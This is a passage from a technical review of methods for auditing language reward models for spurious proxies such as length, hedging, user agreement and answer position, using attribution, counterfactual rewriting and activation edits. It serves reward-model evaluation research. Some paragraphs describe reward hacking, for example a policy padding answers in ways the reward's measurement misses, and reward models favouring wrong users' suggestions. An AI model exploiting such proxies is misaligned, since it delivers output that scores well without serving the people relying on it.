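Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, challenged the measures by replacing the heat maps with random noise, which scored between 0.965 and 0.996 on all three. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, real integrated-gradients maps for a planted stripe scored 0.877 on the known-signal measure, lower than the noise. The noise scores appear to contradict Adebayo and colleagues' earlier report that two random images have a similarity close to zero.

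The definition of SSIM offers a likely explanation. For two unrelated images with the same mean brightness and the same variance σ², it reduces to

$$\frac{C_2}{2\sigma^2+C_2},$$

where C₂ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, usually 0.0009 when pixels range from 0 to 1. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.3, the similarity is 0.005. If someone scales the same images down so that the standard deviation is 0.005, it rises to 0.95. A map in which most values are close to zero can therefore resemble almost anything. A false-alarm score of 0.77 means little until someone computes the score of a random map on the same scale, although the comparison between spurious and normal networks is still useful if both sets of maps have similar scales.

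Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different test, in which a classifier predicts from a heat map whether the network it explains is spurious. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks, then trained the classifier on heat maps from 70 of each and tested it on heat maps from the rest. Chance accuracy is 50%, and random heat maps gave 51%. The real heat maps came from integrated gradients.

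| Planted signal | Accuracy, dSprites | Accuracy, 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 80% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% | 100% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 99% |

On 3dshapes, a dataset of rendered objects, the classifier was almost always right even when the image lacked the signal and belonged to an unmarked class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heat maps that would reveal the problem to a person. This suggests that heat maps contain more information about spurious signals than the user study indicates.

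However, this doesn't give an auditor a usable test. The classifier needed maps from 140 networks whose condition the researchers knew, with the same signal as in the networks under test. Someone auditing one large reward model has no such collection. The person looking at a map didn't know the signal, but the classifier had been trained on maps from networks with that signal. The classifier might also have detected some other effect of training on marked images rather than reliance on the signal.

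A classifier with 80% accuracy also raises many false alarms when few networks are flawed. If one network in ten relied on the signal, and the classifier had the same error rate on those networks as on the rest, only 31% of its alarms would be correct. Combining its results over many images for each network would help, as long as its errors on those images were not all the same.

### Cues that are absent or diffuse

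An unknown cue may not appear in the example the auditor inspects. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a red square in the corner of training photographs of sheep but not of cows. The network then often classified sheep without the square as cows. For one such mistake, a heat map from Grad-CAM, which is not a Shapley method, mainly highlighted the sheep. To find the cause, Bacha and George looked for the training images that had most influenced the decision and mapped which parts of those images were responsible. These maps highlighted the square.

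Interventional Shapley values could do better than Grad-CAM here because they can assign credit to a feature's absence. Suppose the square adds 1 to the score for "sheep" and half the reference images have it. The empty corner of the misclassified photograph then gets −0.5, whereas it would get zero with a single baseline that also lacks the square. Similarly, an answer's lack of flattery can receive negative credit if flattery is a listed attribute. If the players are instead the answer's tokens and the baseline is a masked reply, there is no token to receive that credit.

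Pooling attribution maps over a dataset can reveal a diffuse cue if the auditor suspects the right one. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 chest X-rays. In all but 50 of these images, patients with fluid were one sex and patients without it were the other. They trained a second network on balanced data and a third to predict the patient's sex. For each network, they ranked image regions by average attribution and took each region's median rank over the test set. They then measured how much the biased network's ranking agreed with the sex predictor's beyond what the balanced network could explain.

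The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92. As the researchers added X-rays that broke the link between sex and disease, the correlation fell towards zero. A similar experiment with hair colour and gender in photographs of faces gave correlations of 0.85 to 0.97, which became negative as the data approached balance. The maps came from Grad-CAM, though the procedure can use other attribution methods.

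An auditor could try something similar with a reward model, a length predictor and a second reward model trained on pairs of equal length. But the method assumes that each region means roughly the same thing in every image, and the fortieth word of one answer doesn't correspond to the fortieth word of another. It also measures only how much the regions used by two networks overlap, and the networks could use the same region in different ways.

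### Shortcuts in text

Text classifiers are more comparable to language reward models. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted three kinds of cue in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The simplest was a single invented token that predicted the label. The second predicted the label only when another special token was also present, and the third depended on the order of two tokens. The altered examples increased each dataset by 20%, so the classifiers still had to learn the original task.

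The classifiers scored at least 99.7% on test examples whose label depended only on the cue. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50% on the same examples, so no other words could have revealed the label. A good attribution method should therefore rank the planted tokens first. For a two-token cue, a random ranking would place about 10% of the planted tokens in the top two for a 20-word text and about 1% for a 200-word text.

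Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP, but they tested integrated gradients in eight configurations. They computed the attributions from the classifier's probabilities or its log-odds, with a baseline of zeros or mask tokens, and in 100 or 1,000 steps. Across all the methods in the study, some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple cues, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic did remarkably well on BERT, one of the two model types. In their example of a film review that mentions "eastwood", one gradient method ranks the name highest of all the words, LIME ranks it lowest, and integrated gradients ranks it in between. An auditor checking whether names affect the score could therefore find support for either answer.

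They chose lexical cues partly because word highlights show them well. They point out that a reader would struggle to infer even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted words. Length is even harder to show because its credit is spread over hundreds of tokens.

Later work looked at what attributions show when no token is informative. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 20-token sequences with random labels, and the classifiers performed at chance. Over many examples, each method's highest-ranked token should therefore have fallen equally often at every position. The table gives the distance from this even spread, from 0 (no preference) to 1 (the maximum), across three datasets and both models. The last column gives the same distance for kinds of token, such as full stops or commas.

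| Method | Preference for positions | Preference for kinds of token |
|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.10–0.26 | 0.02–0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04–0.23 | 0.02–0.18 |
| Plain gradient | 0.05–0.66 | 0.01–0.56 |

Kamp and colleagues attribute these preferences partly to the methods, since different methods gave different patterns for the same model. But a network trained on random labels may still respond slightly more to the first token than to the tenth, and an accurate attribution would reflect that. In the dataset of distinct punctuation marks, removing the top-ranked token or everything around it changed the average predicted probability by at most 0.07. Many of the top-ranked tokens may therefore have had only the largest of several tiny attributions. An auditor who looks only at the ranking would report these tokens as findings, but checking the size of the attributions might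 prevent that.

Position also affected attributions in a task that the models could learn. Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences about causes and effects in all six possible orders, so each appeared equally often at the beginning, middle and end. Both models identified causal texts almost perfectly. For ModernBERT, Partition SHAP had a position preference of 0.11, compared with 0.01 for LIME. When an auditor tests whether a reward model favours flattery at the start of a reply, the result may partly reflect the attribution method's own position preference.

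Planted tokens are artificial shortcuts, and more recent work starts from shortcuts already in the data. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model proposes surface patterns as small programs that return true or false for any text. The pipeline keeps the patterns that correlate with a label and tests whether removing each one changes the classifier's prediction. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on nine of ten such patterns and RoBERTa on six. One pattern raised the odds of its label tenfold, but neither model relied on it. An experimenter who took correlation in the data as proof of reliance would have marked a correct attribution of zero to that pattern as a miss.

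Ravuru and Srivastava also searched the preference comparisons in RewardBench 2. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned length, formatting and other properties beyond individual words. They did not test whether any reward model relied on these patterns. If reward models do rely on them, they would be the kind of proxy that token highlights show least clearly.

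### Suppressor variables

Some researchers also count credit given to suppressor variables as a false alarm. A suppressor variable has no association with the target but improves predictions by removing noise from another variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analysed how attribution methods treat these variables in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) report that several popular methods systematically give them credit, and that whether Shapley values do so may depend on the value function.

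For example, suppose people value only an answer's useful content c, while the reward model receives the total length t = c + p and the amount of padding p. Content and padding are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best reward is r = t − p, which equals c. Padding is uncorrelated with people's preferences, but the model needs it to recover the content from the total length.

An answer with average content and one standard deviation of extra padding has c = 0, p = 1 and t = 1, and its reward is zero.

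| Value function | Credit to total length | Credit to padding |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 | −1 |
| Observational | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Integrated gradients with an average answer as the baseline give the same result as the interventional value function. Adding a sentence of padding raises t and p by the same amount and leaves the reward unchanged, but an auditor might conclude from the attributions that the model rewards length and penalises padding. The attributions describe changes to one input at a time, and no edit to the text can change only one input if the measurements are accurate.

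Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about fairness. A protected attribute may have high importance only because the model uses it to remove unwanted variation from other inputs. This problem is not specific to Shapley values. They add that counterfactual explanations may also include such suppressors, even though changing them has no effect on the real target.

For a reward model, though, credit to a suppressor is not really a false alarm, because the reward does depend on the padding measurement. If a policy learned to write padding that the measurement missed, t would rise while p stayed the same, and the reward would rise with no gain in content. An auditor looking for ways to exploit the reward would therefore want to keep that credit. Work such as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) aims to remove it, which suits someone who wants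 to learn about the target.

### Discoveries made with attributions

Attribution methods have also exposed flaws that nobody planted. Researchers used them to find that one network relied on watermarks to identify horses. Adebayo and colleagues list among the successes DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's 2021 paper on chest X-rays, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. A detector that relies on such shortcuts can look accurate on familiar data and fail at a new hospital, so it is valuable to find the flaw before deployment.

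These cases show that attributions can lead people to real shortcuts, but they can't be used to calculate a detection rate because researchers rarely publish cases where they looked at an attribution map and missed a shortcut. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the researchers in many of the successful cases already knew about or suspected the shortcut.

SHAP gave a useful result for a policy in *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal, 2025). In the gridworld MiniGrid, an agent had to pick up whichever of three coloured balls its instructions specified. A red box, which the instructions never mentioned, stood beside the correct ball. The researchers compared a policy built from decision trees with a neural network, and also tested both with the box beside a wrong ball and with no box. The tree-based policy did better in every arrangement.

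They then computed SHAP values for the decision to pick up the ball in one successful run. For the tree-based policy, the correct ball received the most positive credit, followed by the instructions, and the box received little. For the neural network, the cells around the ball received much of the credit and the instructions received negative credit. Both policies succeeded in that run, so success alone would not have revealed this difference.

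The box itself received negative credit in the neural network, so an auditor looking for a positive contribution from the box would not have found one. The evidence for a spurious cue was the credit given to the surrounding cells and the network's poorer performance when the researchers moved or removed the box. This evidence comes from a single run. Still, this is one of the few cases where a Shapley method and a change to the suspected cue gave compatible results.

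### Results by type of cue

In the table, a cue counts as known if the auditor, or the classifier that takes the maps as input, had information about it in advance. A localised cue occupies a definite place in the input.

| Test | Cue | Known? | Localised or diffuse? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, Zhou and colleagues | Five alterations to bird photographs | Known | Mixed | Partly detected; 69% of credit in 40% of the image |
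| Integrated gradients, Adebayo and colleagues | Text tag | Known | Localised | Detected, but with false alarms |
| Integrated gradients, Adebayo and colleagues | Background blur | Known | Diffuse | Missed |
| SmoothGrad shown to people, Adebayo and colleagues | Signals in dog photographs | Unknown | Mixed | Not identified reliably |
| Integrated gradients read by a classifier, Cardozo and colleagues | Square or stripe | Known to the classifier | Localised | Detected; 80–100% accuracy |
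| Integrated gradients read by a classifier, Cardozo and colleagues | Noise over the image | Known to the classifier | Diffuse | Detected; 72–99% accuracy |
| Integrated gradients, Bastings and colleagues | One or two planted tokens | Known | Localised | Varied with configuration |
| SHAP, Fuhrer and colleagues | Box beside the target | Known | Localised | Detected indirectly, in one run |
| Grad-CAM, Bacha and George | Red square, absent from the test image | Unknown | Localised | Missed |
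| Grad-CAM pooled over a dataset, Achara and colleagues | Patient's sex in chest X-rays | Known | Diffuse | Detected |

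## Measuring reliance by changing the proxy directly

Adebayo and colleagues determined which of their networks relied on a hospital tag by adding the tag to images and counting how many classifications changed. An auditor can run the same kind of counterfactual test on a language reward model by rewriting responses so that one attribute changes, scoring both versions of each, and averaging the differences. This test directly follows the definition of reliance and is the text version of the query that Bilodeau and colleagues analysed for numerical inputs. With text, however, a person or language model has to write the changed version, and both seldom change only one thing.

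### Correcting for the rewriter's errors

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to estimate how a reward model's scores depend on whether a response has a given attribute. The naive estimate is the average score of responses that have the attribute minus the average score of those that don't. It includes the effects of anything else that differs between the two groups, just as a regression on labelled attributes does when a label is missing.

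The single-rewrite estimate compares each response with a version in which a language model has switched the attribute. This is better, but GPT-4o, the rewriter in their experiments, also corrects typos and tidies the formatting without being asked. RATE therefore asks the rewriter to switch the attribute back again, and compares the two rewritten versions with each other. For a response y that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

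$$\delta = R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

where R is the reward and Re(y, w) is the rewrite of y with the attribute set to w. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so the tidying should cancel.

To check this, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that a reward model should ignore: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typos only to the reviews that started with one. The table shows one of these reviews, with typos in 30% of its words.

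| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate for this review is −7.6 + 5.6 = −2, as if the reward model penalized opening vowels. The double-rewrite estimate is zero. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers added typos, while RATE stayed close to zero.

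Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, and their effect on the reward must add to the effect of everything else. Length probably violates the first assumption. A rewriter usually adds content when it lengthens an answer and cuts content when it shortens one, so the changes don't cancel. The estimate will be too high if the added content is useful, and too low if it is repetition that the model penalises.

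If the second assumption fails, RATE can give the wrong effect. In the earlier game of correctness and length, lengthening added 1 point to a wrong answer and 3 to a correct one. If the rewriter also corrects every wrong answer it rewrites, RATE compares a long correct answer with a short correct one and gives an effect of 3, even when the original answer was wrong and the true effect was 1.

On several leading reward models of the time, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One model's developers had tried to remove the biases of another model, including its length bias. RATE's estimates indicate that they reduced the length effect less than the naive comparison implied, and may have made the model penalise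 complexity.

### Biases in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa. To separate length from correctness, they used school mathematics problems, where a checker can confirm that a longer answer is still right. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words).

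The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer at chance when the two answers were similar in length, but far more often when the correct answer was long. Several of the recent models were instead more likely to prefer a wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, and seem to have overcorrected. A test that checked only for a preference for long answers would not have caught this.

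The next test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when only the correct answer had this hedge. All five models also preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the same wrong answer with the hedge. Since the hedge is a fixed phrase, this test needs no rewriter and leaves little doubt about what changed.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues changed the user's message instead of the answer. They kept only questions where the reward model already ranked the correct answer first, then added a correct or incorrect suggestion from the user. A model unaffected by the suggestion would agree with it 100% of the time when it was correct and 0% of the time when it was incorrect.

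| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong user | Agreed with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |

The second column is a control. DeBERTa switched away from a correct answer 40% of the time even when the user endorsed it, so any added suggestion seems to disrupt its rankings, and its 63% may not all be sycophancy. The Allen AI model almost never did this, so its 58% is much better evidence of sycophancy.

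The researchers also found that all five models favoured some positions in a list of answer options, with differences of 2% to 28%. Rewards correlated weakly with how typical a response was of particular language models' writing, at about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 for individual models. This correlation was measured in existing text, so it could partly reflect the quality of those models' answers.

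### Audits confined to one set of answers

A bias that developers remove on one set of answers can remain or reverse on the answers that matter. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length over a whole dataset and subtracts it from the rewards. On answers to AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, the correction cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models.

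They then used each reward model for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt (here 64) and the reward model picks one. The reward model compares only answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one among those 64 answers. The table shows its average for the four recent models, on AlpacaEval and on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
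|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

On AlpacaEval, three of the four models ended with a stronger correlation between reward and length than they started with, but now in favour of short answers. On GSM8K, all four ended with a stronger correlation, in favour of long answers. The Allen AI model's accuracy on GSM8K also fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

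Suppose, for example, that one prompt gets answers of 100 and 200 words, both scoring 0, and another gets answers of 300 and 400 words, both scoring 2. Length doesn't affect the score within either prompt. But a line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.8 points per 100 words, and subtracting that line from the scores gives the shorter answer to each prompt the higher score. The gap of 2 between the prompts may be meaningless, since preference data don't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores.

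The correlation within prompts describes the comparisons used to select an answer, but even it doesn't measure reliance, because the longer of two answers to the same question may be better.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove more generally that no score computed from an audit dataset, even a dataset that includes the true quality of every answer, is enough to determine whether removing a bias from the reward will help. They construct four starting policies for which every such score is identical, yet removing the bias helps with some of the policies and does harm with others. The following example uses their formulas with a penalty weight β of 1. The reward is length plus confidence plus quality, each with variance 1 in the starting policy's answers, and developers remove the length term.

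| In the starting policy's answers | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length correlates −0.4 with confidence and 0.3 with quality | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Length correlates 0 with confidence and −0.3 with quality | 0 | +0.3 |

The reward function is the same in both rows, so we could not predict the outcome from it even if we knew it perfectly. Shapley values and counterfactual tests can both establish that a reward relies on length, but predicting what a policy will do also requires answers sampled from that policy.

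The first row resembles the length penalty described earlier. Policies trained with the strongest penalty gave answers averaging 170 tokens, compared with 204 without a penalty. Average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so an evaluation that used only those questions would have missed the drop in accuracy.

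They recommend testing any correction with at least two starting policies, under best-of-N selection or actual training, and recording length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

An auditor can easily follow this advice in a counterfactual test by editing the answers that a policy writes or that best-of-N selection picks. The test's average still describes only those answers. In the feeding task from Tien and colleagues, for example, editing positions in front of the mouth would not have revealed the error at positions behind it.

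### Interventions on internal features

Researchers can also change the reward model instead of the text. Fein and colleagues recorded the model's last internal state for wordy and concise correct answers to the same questions, and took the difference between the two averages as a "length direction". They then removed the component along that direction from each answer's internal state before the model computed its score. They used contrasting pairs in the same way to find directions for hedging and answer position.

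This narrowed the accuracy gap between wordy and concise answers, reduced the penalty for hedging, and reduced the position bias in three models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, with the length direction removed. In best-of-N selection on AlpacaEval, the average size of the within-prompt correlation with length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the selected answers improved for four of the five models.

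The same method did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other losses. They infer that the internal signal for agreement overlaps with useful signals.

How researchers find the direction matters a lot. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder whose coordinates stand for named attributes such as length. It uses controlled rewrites to fix the meaning of each coordinate, and a separate term absorbs changes that all the rewrites share, to keep the rewriter's habits out of the attribute coordinates. But it computes the direction to edit from the covariance between the coordinate and the internal state across ordinary responses, which reintroduces the correlations in the data.

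In the two-feature example, let the internal state be (q, l), where quality q and length l have a correlation of 0.8, and let the reward be q alone. Lengthening an answer without changing its quality moves the state in the direction (0, 1), and removing that direction leaves the reward unchanged. The covariance of the state with length gives a different direction, (0.8, 1), and removing it in full turns the reward into 0.61q − 0.49l. The edited reward penalises length, although the original did not depend on it. Liu and colleagues limit this damage by choosing the strength of each edit so that accuracy on held-out preferences falls by no more than a fixed amount.

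Their edits raised average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8% across five reward models. On a set of human comparisons where style conflicts with preference, one model's accuracy rose from 20.3% to 56.1%. Benchmarks made up of such conflicts can't distinguish a removed bias from a reversed one, since a model that penalised style would do very well on them. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports that the length correction Lamparth and colleagues tested raised one model's accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 50% to 80%, but lowered it from 88% to 60% on the easy part, where the better answer also has the more attractive style.

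Liu and colleagues have better evidence from policies. The edited rewards reduced needless length and sycophancy under both best-of-N selection and training, and an independent language model judged the quality of the responses to be about the same.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* selects individual neurons by how strongly their activity correlates with length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold type, then fixes them at their median values. The effects were small and mixed. One model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0% on pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, but fell from 75.6% to 74.9% on pairs in which they preferred the answer with fewer paragraph breaks. A neuron whose activity tracks length may have little influence on the score, just as a feature can correlate with a reward that doesn't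 depend on it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, likewise distinguish what a model encodes from what it relies on, and penalise the latter during training.

### Finding something to test

A counterfactual test can only confirm or reject a preference that someone already suspects. One way to look for unsuspected preferences is to score every possible one-token response to a prompt and examine the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses this method and finds that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differ systematically in the values they reward. The search needs no hypothesis, but it can't test for preferences about length, organisation or deference, because a single token is too short to show them.

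Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, take a pair of responses that a reward model has ranked and vary them along 15 fixed attributes, including correctness, assertiveness and verbosity. For each attribute, a language model picks out the relevant words, then rewrites the preferred response to be worse in that respect or the other response to be better. A rewrite that flips the ranking is a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is a semifactual.

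In one example, a user asks for advice about school exams. Making the preferred answer vague lowers its score but keeps it above the other answer, while making it encourage cheating drops it below. Jiang and colleagues then count how often changing each attribute flips the ranking across many pairs of answers.

Only one of their three reward models had trained on the harmlessness data, which gave them a partial check on the results. When they made preferred responses worse, that model's ranking of the attributes correlated at only 0.16 and 0.10 with the rankings of the other two, which correlated at 0.68 with each other. Harmlessness was among the attributes that model was most sensitive to. Unexpectedly, the score went up when a rewrite made a refusal to discuss betting on dog fights disrespectful, and two larger reward models showed similar behaviour.

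The flip rate depends on the score gap between the original responses as well as on the attribute. An edit that always lowers a response's score by 1 point flips every pair with a gap under 1 point and no others. Flip rates are therefore better for comparing attributes on the same pairs than for comparing datasets. Jiang and colleagues also don't correct for the rewriter's side effects.

RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues, is a language model that reads two ranked responses and, instead of using a fixed list, proposes "mechanisms", short descriptions of what the reward model may be rewarding. Each mechanism is then tested by adding it to the lower-scoring response, which should raise that response's score, and by removing it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower that response's score.

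Requiring both results partly protects against a rewriter that improves every text it rewrites. If rewriting alone adds half a point, an irrelevant mechanism passes the first test but fails the second.

He et al. train the explainer first to imitate mechanisms written by GPT-4o, then to prefer mechanisms that passed both tests over ones that did not. The table gives the results for one reward model, FsfairX, with a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 as the trained explainer.

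| Source of the mechanisms | Passed when added | Passed when removed | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attributes from the list of 15 | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| Explainer before training on feedback | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| Explainer after training on feedback | 65% | 59% | 48% |

In the other eight combinations of reward model and explainer tested, the final figure ranged from 38% to 45%. Training on feedback clearly helps, but more than half of the plausible explanations still failed at least one test, so people who accept an explanation of a reward model because it sounds right will often be wrong.

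From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, the method identified six suspected biases: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details back, adding related topics, assertive phrasing and precise-looking uncertainty ranges. A language model helped decide which mechanisms were unrelated to quality. Testing the reward model could not settle this, because adding a mechanism raises the score whether or not people wanted it rewarded.

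He and colleagues then trained that reward model on rejected answers to which they had added these features. Its accuracy on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of general preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on having found the right biases.

Lamparth and colleagues describe a related search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in which language models proposed attributes and tested them on rewrites that preserved length. For the Skywork reward model built on Llama 8B, 10 of 17 candidate attributes raised the reward even though a strong language model judged the rewrites worse. One of the 10 was triple spacing between words, which few auditors would have thought to check.

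### Comparison with Shapley attribution

The table compares counterfactual rewriting with Shapley values for text.

| | Shapley attribution | Counterfactual rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed beforehand | Players and a value function | An attribute and instructions for changing it |
| Scores per response | Often hundreds, covering all players | Two per attribute with RATE |
| Correlated attributes | Credit spreads, or depends on unnatural hybrids | No effect if the rewriter changes only the attribute |
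| Dependence on a rewriter | None when the players are masked tokens | Heavy |
| Diffuse attributes | Credit split among tokens or hidden in the baseline | Testable if a rewrite can isolate them |

The difference in computation between rewriting and Shapley methods depends on how many attributes an auditor wants to test. Suppose an attribute's effect varies between responses with a standard deviation of 2 points. Estimating the average effect with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 responses, each rewritten twice, for a total of 800 rewrites and 800 scores. A Shapley method that samples 500 coalitions per response would need 200,000 scores, but it would cover every token at once. Rewriting is also cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

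Like RATE, Shapley values require a rewriter when the players are attributes instead of tokens. Computing exact values for ten attributes requires a version of each response for all 1,024 combinations, while testing the ten separately with RATE takes 20 rewrites per response.

Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as a reward model and selected film reviews so that length was increasingly correlated with positive sentiment. The naive estimate of length's effect grew with the correlation, while RATE's rewrite-based estimate stayed near zero. Observational Shapley values would change with the correlation, as the naive estimate did. But rewriting can't always separate correlated attributes. For example, no rewrite can remove an answer's reasoning and keep its full explanation of that reasoning.

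The rewriter's style can also distort the results. If a reward model gives higher scores to text in that style, every rewrite scores higher. RATE cancels this gain if it is constant, but not if it appears only when the rewriter makes an answer longer or more polite. Repeating the test with a second rewriter, or with a fixed phrase like the hedge Fein and colleagues used, helps expose the problem.

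### Attribution to propose, a rewrite to decide

The two methods can be used in sequence, first attribution to find a candidate feature, then a counterfactual test to determine whether the reward relies on it. Michaud and colleagues did this by hand when they used a gradient map to find that the second image mattered, then handmade inputs to work out the rule. For a language reward model, the procedure could run as follows.

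1. Compute attributions on one part of the data and look for tokens, phrases or positions that repeatedly receive credit with no obvious link to quality.
2. Turn each suspicion into an edit with a predicted direction, such as "removing the opening compliment will lower the score".
3. Make the edit in responses that played no part in the first step, both adding and removing the feature, and compare rewrites with rewrites of rewrites.
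4. Repeat the test on answers that best-of-N selection or a trained policy prefers.

The third step uses separate responses because a search through many features will turn up some that look important by chance. If an auditor tests 100 irrelevant attributes at the usual 5% level, about five will seem to matter, so the auditor needs a stricter threshold when testing more attributes.

The weak point is the first step, attribution, because a proxy it misses doesn't get tested. It is most likely to miss length. An auditor should therefore test length, confidence and agreement with the user regardless of the attributions.

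It is also unclear whether Shapley values are the best source of suggestions. GPT-4o proposed mechanisms just by reading pairs of responses, and 36% of those mechanisms passed both tests. Nobody appears to have measured the corresponding rate for features that Shapley values rank highly in a language reward model. Researchers could measure it with the add and remove tests, without planting a bias first.
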